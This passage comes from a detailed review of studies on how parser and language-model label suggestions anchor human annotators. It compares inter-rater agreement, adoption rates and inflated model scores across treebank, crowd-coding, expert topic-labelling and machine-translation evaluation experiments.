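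By these figures, programs in 2016 appeared to match or exceed human agreement, which was awkward for parsing research. Taggers had scored above 97% on this kind of newswire for more than a decade, and the best parsers found the right head for about 94.6% of words. But a program trained on a treebank learns that treebank's conventions, and the Penn Treebank's tags had begun as a tagger's output. The scores are also now out of date. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) reports a labelled attachment score of 91.5 on the English Web Treebank for UDPipe 2.0, a conventional parser. This is well above the 82 of Turbo and RBG, although learner essays are harder for parsers trained on other text.

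Berzak and colleagues also warn that anchoring can cause spurious disagreement. In the worked model, this happens when only one of two raters adopts a wrong suggestion.

### Better and worse suggestions

A small experiment in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) roughly matches the worked model's case of steady agreement and falling accuracy. Two raters tagged 50 newswire sentences by hand. Later they corrected automatic tags on the same sentences, half from a tagger that was right on 96.4% of words and half from one that was right on 81.6%.

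Chance-corrected agreement was 0.947 when the raters annotated by hand and 0.983 when they corrected the better tagger's output. Much of the increase came from better accuracy, since the weaker rater improved from 94.1% to 97.1% and the stronger rater stayed at about 98%. With the worse tagger, agreement was 0.944, almost the same as by hand. The weaker rater improved slightly, but the stronger one fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, making mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration.

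Both raters said they had concentrated more without suggestions. The stronger rater's mistakes were scattered when tagging by hand, but the version corrected from even the better tagger's output repeated one of that tagger's regular errors, labelling past participles as adjectives. The accuracy figures are approximate because they were measured against the Penn Treebank's own labels, and Fort and Sagot considered the stronger rater's hand tagging of some sentences better than those labels.

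Agreement also changed little with the quality of suggestions in a Norwegian treebank. In *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation*, Skjærholt (2013) gave two trained linguists the output of three parsers, with labelled attachment scores of 47, 68 and 84, without telling them which parser they were correcting. Their agreement on heads and relations was 94.0%, 94.4% and 95.3%. Agreement on heads alone stayed flat, which Skjærholt takes as a sign that better parsers did not unduly influence the raters. He adds that a rise in agreement could mean either that the labels were closer to a correct analysis or that the raters were "more biased by the parser". The study could not distinguish these explanations because it did not measure the raters' accuracy.

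The main evidence in favour of correcting parser output comes from a Czech experiment that measured accuracy. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four raters label some texts from scratch and correct a strong parser's output on others. With no other aids, raters chose the correct head and relation for 94.5% of words when working from scratch and 95.0% when correcting the parser. Kappa for relations, calculated where two raters had chosen the same head, rose from 0.96 to 0.99. Across all conditions, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting the parser. The team concluded that parser output makes annotation faster and more consistent without reducing its quality.

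That conclusion is fair for single labels, but part of the extra consistency comes from raters making the same mistakes. The published kappas imply that two raters disagreed on a word's head or relation about 8% of the time from scratch and 5% of the time with the parser. Each rater's error rate barely changed (5.5% from scratch and 5.0% with the parser). The arithmetic used for the Penn Treebank puts matching mistakes at a little over 1% of words from scratch and about 2.5% with the parser. Rounding makes both figures rough, but raters who are wrong equally often and disagree less must share more of their mistakes. The study could detect these mistakes because two raters had labelled each text without the parser, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled every difference between the four versions.

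Giving each rater a different program's suggestions makes such matches less likely. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) did this for Alsatian, a group of German dialects, using several parsers and the language model Mistral Large. The two raters still agreed well, with a kappa of at least 0.90 for parts of speech in every batch. They changed more labels where the suggestions were poor, and Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the raters did not accept suggestions uncritically. For every tool, however, the raters' own part-of-speech tags matched the suggestions two to four percentage points more often than the consensus tags did. This suggests that each rater had kept some suggestions that were dropped after discussion with a colleague who had started from different ones.

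## Community conversations labelled with GPT-4's suggestions

Treebank raters work from long guidelines that settle most cases. The themes people raise in conversation are harder to define, so a suggested label can sway raters more. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions on raters in a preregistered experiment.

The data were 200 quotes from small-group conversations about the pandemic and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels under seven themes. "Employers", for example, marks a quote in which the speaker's workplace influenced a health decision. A quote could have several labels or none. GPT-4 labelled each quote once, using the same codebook.

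Five crowd workers then labelled each quote in each of four conditions. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels below the quote, introduced as "Suggested tags:". A third group saw the same list introduced as "Suggested tags from AI:". The fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options. Each rater worked in only one condition, so no one in the control group had already seen suggestions in another condition.

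There were also two partial replications. One used text suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on the New York quotes. The other used GPT-4's text suggestions on 200 quotes from Boston conversations, with a separate codebook and control group. At 20 quotes per rater, each of the resulting seven groups needs 50 people, or 350 in total, the number Schroeder and colleagues give in the published abstract. The results below follow the preprint, where the total is 410, perhaps because some raters left quotes unfinished and others took over.

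### How many of GPT-4's labels the raters chose

The main measure is overlap, the share of a quote's GPT-4 labels that enough of the five raters also chose, averaged over all quotes.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Blind | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Pre-highlighting produced the 38% in the last row. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them. With Llama's suggestions, the three figures were 65%, 53% and 30%.

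These percentages compare the raters with the model, leave out any label that raters chose and GPT-4 did not, and are not corrected for chance, so they are not kappa or alpha. The last row is the closest to inter-rater agreement because five people had to make the same choice, but it covers only the labels that GPT-4 proposed. Before the main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for blind raters and found low to medium agreement, depending on the label. They report no alpha for assisted raters, but argue that it inherently rises when several people see the same suggestions. The worked model mostly supports this claim, although agreement falls in some of its cases.

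The table gives bounds on the adoption rate $a$. On average, blind raters chose GPT-4's labels between 30% and 54% of the time, and assisted raters chose them between 65% and 78% of the time. The table allows only ranges because it doesn't show how many votes went to labels that fell short of a majority. In the worked model, $a$ is the share of the gap between the blind rate and 100% that the suggestions close, so it is between 0.24 and 0.68.

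Majority voting makes the effect larger, even though it is meant to protect against individual mistakes. If 40% of blind raters would choose a particular suggested label, it wins a majority among five blind raters 32% of the time. At an adoption rate of 0.5, each rater chooses it with probability 0.7, and it wins a majority 84% of the time.

New York raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters who saw the suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the task and the community better.

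Raters failed about 12% of the comprehension checks, with no significant difference between conditions. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic assurance that raters did not rely on the suggestions so heavily that they failed to understand the task. But the New York checks were cases on which 13 or 14 of 15 blind raters had agreed. Suggestions probably have the least influence on cases this clear, so the checks would miss anchoring on ambiguous ones.

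### Scoring GPT-4 on labels it suggested

Researchers often use majority labels like these as reference labels to score a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labels that are in the reference set) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model gives a label to 10 quotes, the reference set has it on 8, and 6 quotes are in both groups, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

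Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the majority vote of blind raters and 0.79 against the majority vote of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. Only the reference labels differed between the two calculations. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Berzak and colleagues found the same kind of inflation for parsers, but it was much smaller.

The increase varied by label. For quotes about a post-pandemic future, GPT-4 already scored 0.81 against blind raters, and the score did not change. For trust in community organisations, it rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The five labels with the lowest blind scores gained 0.43 on average, compared with 0.18 for the five with the highest. Low scores have more room to rise, but the inflation was still greatest where GPT-4 had matched people worst. A researcher who had only the assisted labels could not tell which labels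 had low blind scores.

Both models are now old, so 0.47 is a poor guide to how well current models would do on this task. The circularity, however, arises with any model whose suggestions influence the labels used to score it.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that standard evaluation practice advises against scoring a model this way, but expect it to become more common as projects ask people to approve a model's output. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), for example, two raters checked a language model's yes/no labels for sentiment and emotion on 40 text fragments, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers removed the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 fragments. The slight fall is somewhat reassuring, but the test was small and apparently measured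 only raw agreement.

### A different answer about vaccination

The suggestions also changed what the labels appear to show about New Yorkers. "Basing decisions on data" applies when a speaker mentions considering data, research or evidence about vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority of raters gave this label to 4 of the 200 quotes, the fewest for any of the three intrinsic motivations in the codebook. When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority gave it to 19 quotes, and it tied for second with "Getting back to normal".

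Someone using the blind labels to plan a health campaign would conclude that people rarely mentioned evidence as a reason for their decisions. The assisted labels suggest that people mentioned evidence about as often as wanting their normal lives back. In both cases, a majority of five people had approved the labels.

### Was GPT-4 right?

The assisted count could be the better one. Blind raters had to keep 20 labels in mind, and they could leave the codebook after three minutes. They may have overlooked labels that applied, and a suggestion would then have been a useful reminder. The codebook may also have confused them. In the published version, the example for the label about not wanting to catch the virus is a sentence about a church helping with childcare, apparently copied from another label.

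The two models also matched each other better than either matched the blind majority, with Llama scoring an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4. This could mean that both models picked up something the crowd missed. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, examine when language models can label human perspectives better than people do, so this is a serious possibility. But models can also match because they make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

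GPT-4's general record doesn't settle the matter either. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) compared its labels with human reference labels on a range of tasks. Their quality was generally high but varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset, and GPT-4 often diverged from human judgement.

The experiment cannot show who was right because Schroeder and colleagues used the blind crowd's labels as their only baseline. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labelled quotes from the conversations, and their labels could have served as a third standard.

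The published scores fit both explanations. If raters in both assisted groups had found the right labels, GPT-4 and Llama would each match the truth at about 0.79. If the models' mistakes were also unrelated, they would match each other at about 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62, which is the score Llama received. But both models could also score 0.79 if each group had moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw.

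Scoring GPT-4 on the labels made with Llama's suggestions would help separate the two explanations. If the raters who saw Llama's suggestions had found the right labels, GPT-4 should still score about 0.79. If they had only moved from the blind labels towards Llama's, GPT-4 should score no higher than about 0.62. The paper does not report this comparison, but Schroeder and colleagues released a dataset of the blind and assisted labels.

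They also raise a third possibility, that GPT-4 and the crowd defined a label differently. This may have happened with "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's blind F1 was only 0.20. If so, raters who adopt its suggestions would be measuring GPT-4's version of the concept, however carefully they read each quote. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to treating disagreement between people as technical noise. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers who cite agreement between assisted raters as evidence of reliability need to be confident that the model's interpretation is more correct than people's, which can be hard to verify on subjective tasks.

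### The same raters, blind and then assisted

The groups in this experiment were made up of different people, but in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) the same raters worked under both conditions. They labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse. They worked blind in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second.

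Raters agreed much more in the second round. How often they used each label, and which labels they used together, also changed significantly. The model's labels did not shift similarly, which makes it less likely that the comments differed between rounds. Francis and colleagues conclude that using language models in this way erodes the raters' subjectivity.

The order of the rounds weakens that conclusion, because every rater had already practised on the task before seeing a suggestion, and practice alone could make their labels more alike. Having half the raters start with suggestions would have separated the effect of practice from that of the suggestions. The pilot in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* used a counterbalanced design for this kind of comparison.

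### Policy experts and school analysts

Crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence, and Schroeder and colleagues ask whether experts would resist more. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had already run a study with four experts in international policy. The experts read interviews about AI policy in India and assigned each paragraph topics from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview without seeing GPT-4's suggested topics and another with them on screen, and each interview was labelled by one expert under each condition.

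The experts' average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 when they worked blind and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. It was higher with suggestions in all four interviews, by 0.09 to 0.48. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%, which implies that F1 rose from roughly 0.50 to 0.75. The inflation is almost as large as with the crowd workers. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

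The study is too small to give a precise estimate. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but they treat 176 paragraphs as separate observations when only four people made the choices. No interview was labelled by two assisted experts, so the study has no figure for agreement between assisted experts.

Suggestions can also limit what people look for, as an earlier stage of the study shows. Two experts who worked from scratch produced a combined list of 27 topics. Two others who started from GPT-4's list of 22 produced a combined list of 12, because they mostly merged or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding new ones. All four then agreed on the final 20 topics. Five of these had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts insisted on keeping.

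A follow-up study, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), did measure agreement between assisted raters. Six analysts assigned 13 topics to passages from school improvement plans written by principals in Missouri. Each analyst labelled some plans without suggestions, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and a warning about anchoring.

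| | Blind | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Model's precision | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's recall | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Warning analysts to be sceptical of the suggestions barely changed their agreement with the model or with each other. This study has the same confound as the housing study. Every analyst worked first without suggestions, then with them, and finally with both the suggestions and the warning, so practice could explain some of the rise in kappa.

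The calculation used for the crowd workers gives adoption rates of roughly 0.49 for the policy experts and 0.41 for the school analysts without a warning. Both rates are within the range for the crowd workers and a little above the 0.32 to 0.39 for the linguists who corrected parser output.

If the suggestions behaved like the labels of one more analyst, an adoption rate of 0.41 would raise kappa from 0.57 to about 0.64, but it rose to 0.71. The analysts may have agreed more because of practice, or because they relied on the model most in the same doubtful passages. With six analysts, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

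Experts also adopt suggestions on more factual tasks. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2026), experts extracting details of events from news reports adopted the AI's version 60% of the time and took 25% less time. That 60% presumably includes details the experts would have extracted the same way unaided, so $a$ would be below 60%.

Suggestions did not significantly change how often the school analysts used any of the 13 topics. This is the best evidence of limited harm in these expert studies, and Akter and colleagues conclude from it that analysts were not significantly over-relying on the AI, although they also report evidence of anchoring. But a real change could easily have gone undetected. For the more common topics, the standard errors were about six to eight percentage points, so even a ten-point shift would usually not have been significant. Analysts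 could also have applied a topic to different passages without changing how often they used it overall.

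## Translation errors marked in advance by a model

The policy experts and school analysts saw suggestions for the same labels they had to give. Translation researchers have tried less direct help, in which a model marks the errors in a translation but doesn't suggest a score. Raters still agreed much more on the score than without the marks.

The method builds on error span annotation, in which a rater compares a source text with its translation, highlights each error as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). Raters mark errors first so that they have them in mind when they choose a score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced this procedure as a faster alternative to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts also classify each error and a formula turns their marks into a score.

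In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GEMBA, a system built on GPT-4, mark the errors first. Raters could delete, change or add marks before scoring. GEMBA errs on the side of marking too much, because people can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missed error.

The texts were 13 sets of English-to-German translations, one of them by people, from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest between translation systems. Each set had 207 segments. The raters were professional translators and native speakers of German. A second team repeated the assisted task, and about 30% of the raters redid their own work two months later.

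| Rank correlation | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Between raters, marked errors | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same rater two months later, scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same rater two months later, marked errors | 0.282 | 0.689 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings put the translations in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The MQM formula first converts marked errors into a number, usually by subtracting 1 for each minor error and 5 for each major one.

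Zouhar and colleagues accept that raters agreed more on marked errors because GEMBA had marked them in advance. Unassisted raters marked 0.45 errors per segment and assisted raters marked 1.63, close to GEMBA's 1.51. Mean scores fell from 81.8 without assistance to 76.7 with it.

These counts give a rough lower bound on the adoption rate $a$. Unassisted raters made only 0.45 marks per segment, so they could have matched at most about 30% of GEMBA's marks. Assisted raters kept roughly three quarters of GEMBA's marks, so $a$ was about 0.6 or more. That is higher than the estimates for the linguists and the school analysts.

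Most of the reported time saving also comes from the extra marks. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but time per segment fell only from 58 to 52.

### Agreeing with oneself

Researchers use a rater's consistency over time as a sign of a stable view of the material. But a rater who sees the same suggestion twice can be consistent by following it both times. In the worked model, a shared suggestion raises agreement between one rater's two sittings just as it does between two raters.

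The figures fit this explanation. After two months, assisted raters agreed with their own earlier work about as well as they agreed with the other team, so little of what they reproduced was specific to the individual rater. Oddly, unassisted raters agreed with themselves less than with each other, possibly because only some of them repeated the task.

The size of the gain also depends on the statistic. Under Pearson correlation, which uses the scores and not just their order, agreement between raters rose only from 0.482 to 0.520, and self-consistency from 0.403 to 0.460. Pearson gives extra weight to translations far from the average, and raters probably agree on the terrible ones without help. If so, the marks mainly helped raters agree on how to order translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank alone.

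### The case that raters did not over-rely on GEMBA

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was low. They first point out that raters made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, which is evidence against growing complacency. They recognise that this does not rule out raters having trusted the marks too much from the start.

The researchers therefore planted errors that GEMBA had left unmarked. For example, they changed the end of "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "squirrels are never". Each rater saw both the damaged and the original translation.

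| Check | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Rater marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Rater gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

Assisted raters were better at finding the planted errors, which is good evidence that they were still reading the text. They did worse on the check that used scores, which are what the method is meant to produce. This may be because GEMBA's marks had already lowered their scores for the original versions, leaving a smaller gap between those scores and the scores for the versions with planted errors.

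These checks test whether raters catch errors that GEMBA missed, but not whether they reject its marks on correct passages, so a rater could pass every check and still accept several false marks.

Raters accepted 84% of GEMBA's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after. The authors take this as a sign that raters notice the AI's mistakes. But the planted error was in neither of these documents, so the acceptance of some marks apparently depended on how much raters trusted GEMBA at the time.

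When GEMBA marked no errors in a segment, raters added none 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that GEMBA misses few errors, and suggest that evaluators could save almost a quarter of the budget by skipping such segments. But the figure could also be this high because raters search less carefully when nothing is highlighted.

Their last piece of evidence is a comparison with MQM scores that experts had produced separately for the contest. The table shows how well each method's results correlate with those scores, first for whole systems and then for single segments. The two rows use different rank statistics, so they are not comparable.

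| Correlation with the expert scores | Unassisted raters | Assisted raters | GEMBA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the 13 sets | 0.973 | 0.962 | 0.973 |
| Ranking single segments | 0.240 | 0.292 | 0.416 |

Assisted raters ranked systems about as well as unassisted ones. They put 73 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, compared with 74 for unassisted raters. But GEMBA also got 74 without any human involvement. Raters could have done about as well by accepting every mark and scoring accordingly, so this test cannot rule out over-reliance.

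The segment-level results are better evidence that the suggestions helped. Assisted scores were closer to the experts' than unassisted scores were, so at least some of the extra agreement came from more accurate scoring. GEMBA's own scores were much closer still, and the assisted raters kept only about 30% of its advantage. The scoring formula doesn't explain GEMBA's lead, because a separate team of human raters whose marks went through the same formula reached only 0.239. However, Zouhar and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the contest data in training.

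### Whether the final score escapes the bias

Assisted scores also gave more stable rankings. Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems on random subsets of the segments and checked how often pairs of systems kept the same order as on the full set. The average was 95.2% for assisted scores and 93.9% for unassisted ones. They write that this is not a result of automation bias because "only the annotators themselves assign the final score."

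This argument conflicts with their main reason for using the method. They describe its biggest advantage as priming, in which the marks prepare the rater to give a score. Unassisted raters are also primed, but each by their own marks. With GEMBA, both teams start from the same marks, so any effect those marks have on the scores is common to both teams.

A small calculation shows how strong the shared effect would have to be. Suppose each assisted score is the score the rater would have given blind plus a shift that depends only on GEMBA's marks. If the shift is unrelated to the blind scores and its variance is a fraction $v$ of theirs, a blind correlation of $r$ between two raters becomes

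$$r' = \frac{r + v}{1 + v}$$

The rise in Pearson correlation from 0.482 to 0.520 requires a $v$ of only about 0.08, so a modest shift in everyone's scores would be enough to produce it, even if no rater became more careful. The shift could reflect real errors that people would otherwise overlook, and the segment-level results suggest that it partly does. But the scores do not become independent just because a person chose each one.

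Stability has the same weakness as agreement. GEMBA's marks alone reached 95.6%, slightly more than the assisted scores, which the authors explain by saying that GEMBA acts like a single rater, so there is no disagreement between raters. Their proof that stable rankings indicate good ratings assumes that the method is not biased towards any particular system. A method that always favoured one system would also give very stable rankings.

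### GPT-4's translations came first

Zouhar and colleagues had reason to suspect such a bias. GPT-4 produced one of the 13 sets of translations, and both GEMBA and the assisted raters ranked it best. They treat this as a weakness of the method and suggest using two different language models to make the marks. The ranking alone doesn't prove bias, since GPT-4's translations may have been the best. A more direct test would be whether GPT-4's scores held up better than other systems' when raters switched from working without GEMBA's marks to working with them.

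They also warn against using the method to produce labels for evaluating automatic metrics, because the labels are biased towards whichever metric made the marks. The same circularity inflated the parsers' scores and GPT-4's F1.

### Giving raters different models' marks

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025) tested the idea in *MQM Re-Annotation* with a design that separates some of these effects. They used news texts from the same 2023 contest, translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Three professional raters first marked each document from scratch. They then corrected existing marks without being told whether these were their own, another rater's or a model's. One of the three corrected marks from GEMBA, and another corrected marks from a system based on Gemini.

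The table shows how far two raters' highlighted passages overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters compared | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Two blind raters | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| A blind rater and one correcting his or her own marks | 0.337 | 0.384 |
| A blind rater and one correcting a model's marks | 0.352 | 0.411 |
| Two raters correcting different models' marks | 0.380 | 0.422 |

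The third row is the strongest evidence in this field that suggestions can improve labels. Assisted raters matched the blind raters better than other blind raters did, and a shared suggestion cannot explain this because the blind raters had seen no marks. However, much of the improvement came from looking at the text a second time, since raters who corrected their own marks also improved. The model's marks added a further 0.015 and 0.027.

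These raters also edited more heavily than those in the earlier study. They kept only 48% of the models' marks unchanged and added about two new marks for each one they were given. When working from scratch, they had found 2.7 times as many errors as the models. GEMBA may therefore miss more errors than Zouhar and colleagues inferred from the segments that raters left alone. These results also make it more likely that many of GEMBA's extra marks were real errors that raters who marked sparingly had overlooked.

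Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would accept false marks, by marking major errors at random places that no rater had marked. Raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few raters accepted far more false marks than the others did. One rater kept 79%.

GPT-4's error marks poorly represent what current models can do. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that detects error spans as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Suggestions of that quality would introduce fewer shared mistakes into the raters' labels.

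### What the translation contests did next

Kocmi and Zouhar both helped organise WMT's 2025 contest, but its raters marked the errors themselves. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters used ordinary error span annotation for 14 of 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. It does not discuss the assisted version. The earlier warning would have been reason enough to avoid that version, since a sister contest uses the same human labels to evaluate metrics. The organisers also stopped using planted errors as a quality check because of their cost and low reliability, which is a reason to give the 71% detection rate less weight.

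In the 2025 results, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair. Human raters placed it considerably lower, and put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used metrics, including a version of GEMBA, as its training signal. If GEMBA had marked the errors in advance, raters would have started from the output of a metric that one of the competing systems had been trained to score well on.

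For 2026, the WMT organisers announced a plan to make ratings more consistent in another way, through contrastive evaluation, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026). *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested this on English-to-Japanese translations without any marks from a model. When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, and time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves. In a smaller test with one translation at a time, clearer guidelines and a better interface narrowed the gap between raters from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

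The other translations on the screen can also influence a rater, but apparently not by much. Showing a translation beside a stronger one lowered its score by about half a point, a tenth of the drop that accompanied GEMBA's marks. The reference labels for error detection in the 2026 contest for automatic metrics are due to come from these contrastive human ratings.

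## Two studies in which suggestions shifted labels little

Riley and colleagues' best evidence that suggestions can improve labels came from comparing raters who saw suggestions with raters who didn't. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues had already made this comparison in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), using a task on which even experts agree only moderately. They concluded that suggestions introduced no noteworthy bias.

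### Experts marking steps of diagnostic reasoning

University students had worked through online cases and written short explanations of their reasoning in German. In the medical cases they diagnosed a fictional patient, and in the teaching cases they looked for the cause of a fictional pupil's behavioural problems. Raters marked four kinds of reasoning step in these texts: generating a hypothesis, generating evidence, evaluating evidence and drawing a conclusion. A step could start and end anywhere in a text, so raters could disagree about its boundaries as well as its type.

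In medicine, five experts labelled 457 texts, and three of the experts saw suggestions. In teaching, four experts labelled 394 texts, and two of the experts saw suggestions. All the experts had labelled earlier texts without suggestions, and the model that made the suggestions was trained on the consensus labels for those earlier texts. Schulz and colleagues told the assisted raters to accept a suggestion only if they would have marked the same step without it.

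The table gives agreement as a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for segments of any length.

| | Blind raters | Assisted raters | One blind, one assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, before any suggestions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Medicine, first batch | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Medicine, second batch | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Medicine, third batch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Medicine, whole experiment | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
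| Teaching, before any suggestions | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Teaching, first batch | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Teaching, second batch | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Teaching, third batch | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Teaching, whole experiment | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The figures for the whole experiment include later batches, and in some of these the assisted group worked without suggestions. The 0.48 for medicine is misleading because in one batch a blind rater marked the evaluation of evidence so differently from everyone else that alpha fell to −0.47. Without that batch, the averages in medicine are 0.63 for blind raters, 0.66 for assisted raters and 0.64 for mixed pairs.

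The last column is the key test of whether suggestions pull labels away from human judgement. If they do, an assisted rater and a blind one should agree less than two blind raters do. In both fields, the assisted-blind pairs agreed about as well as the blind pairs, so Schulz and colleagues considered the bias negligible.

A second check also suggests little harm. The raters unknowingly relabelled 50 texts they had seen before. The assisted raters matched their own earlier labels about as well as the blind raters matched theirs, with average alphas of 0.76 and 0.79 in medicine and 0.71 for both groups in teaching.

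### What the cross-group test can miss

The assisted raters did move towards the model's labels. While they were seeing its suggestions, their agreement with it was about 0.1 higher than the blind raters', whereas the two groups had differed by at most 0.03 beforehand. In a later batch without suggestions, the difference almost disappeared in teaching but was still 0.07 in medicine, so some raters may have learned to label more like the model.

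If we treat alpha as kappa, these figures imply an adoption rate of about 0.2 in both fields, lower than in any of the earlier studies. The worked model predicts that this rate would lower agreement between assisted and blind raters by only about 0.03 in medicine and 0.05 in teaching.

A fall of that size may have occurred. In the batches where nobody saw suggestions, mixed pairs agreed slightly more than blind pairs, by an average of 0.03 in medicine and 0.02 in teaching. In the first three batches with suggestions, this advantage disappeared, a drop of about 0.05 in medicine and 0.02 in teaching. With so few batches, the drop could easily be chance.

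The test also has a more basic limit when two labels suit a passage equally well. If half of blind raters choose each label, two blind raters match half the time. An assisted rater who always takes the suggestion also matches a blind rater half the time, but two such assisted raters always match. Complete anchoring on such passages therefore raises agreement within the assisted group without changing agreement between the groups. With two possible labels, agreement between the groups falls only when suggestions lead raters to a label that most blind raters would not choose.

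Something like this may have happened in teaching. The worked model predicts an alpha of about 0.63 between raters who adopt a fifth of all suggestions regardless of the passage, which is lower than the 0.71 that the blind raters averaged over the first three batches. The assisted raters averaged 0.78, so they probably adopted the same suggestions in passages where they would otherwise have disagreed. Those suggestions may well have been right, but the study had no independent labels to check them against, because its final labels came from the same raters' votes and meetings.

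Schulz and colleagues also gave each assisted rater a personal model, trained on that rater's own earlier labels. Agreement between the assisted raters in teaching was 0.72 in this batch, down from 0.80 in the third. Schulz and colleagues attribute the drop to different models biasing the raters in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with a negligible bias. But agreement between the blind raters also fell over the same period, from 0.73 to 0.67, so harder texts could explain most of the drop among the assisted raters.

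*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to check its own coders against the experts who had labelled the texts of three earlier studies. It found no evidence that the coders disagreed with the experts more than with each other. In one of the three studies, the coders agreed with the experts more often than with each other. This can happen when one group is consistent and the other group's labels vary around the consistent group's labels. Experts agreed with each other on 93% of texts in general but on only 60% of the texts on which language models disagreed. If people and models find the same texts hard, many of the suggestions that sway raters will be on texts where the cross-group test has little to detect.

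### Event boundaries in surveillance videos

The video study introduced earlier, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 raters, all university volunteers with no labelling experience. They divided short surveillance clips into events, classified each event, and marked it as normal or abnormal.

Each rater labelled five clips with suggestions and five without, and half the raters started with suggestions. This produced 180 sessions on 30 clips, with three assisted and three blind raters for each clip. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds.

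The study measures agreement by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which compares two ways of dividing the same material into groups. In a common form,

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U,V) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - E[I]}$$

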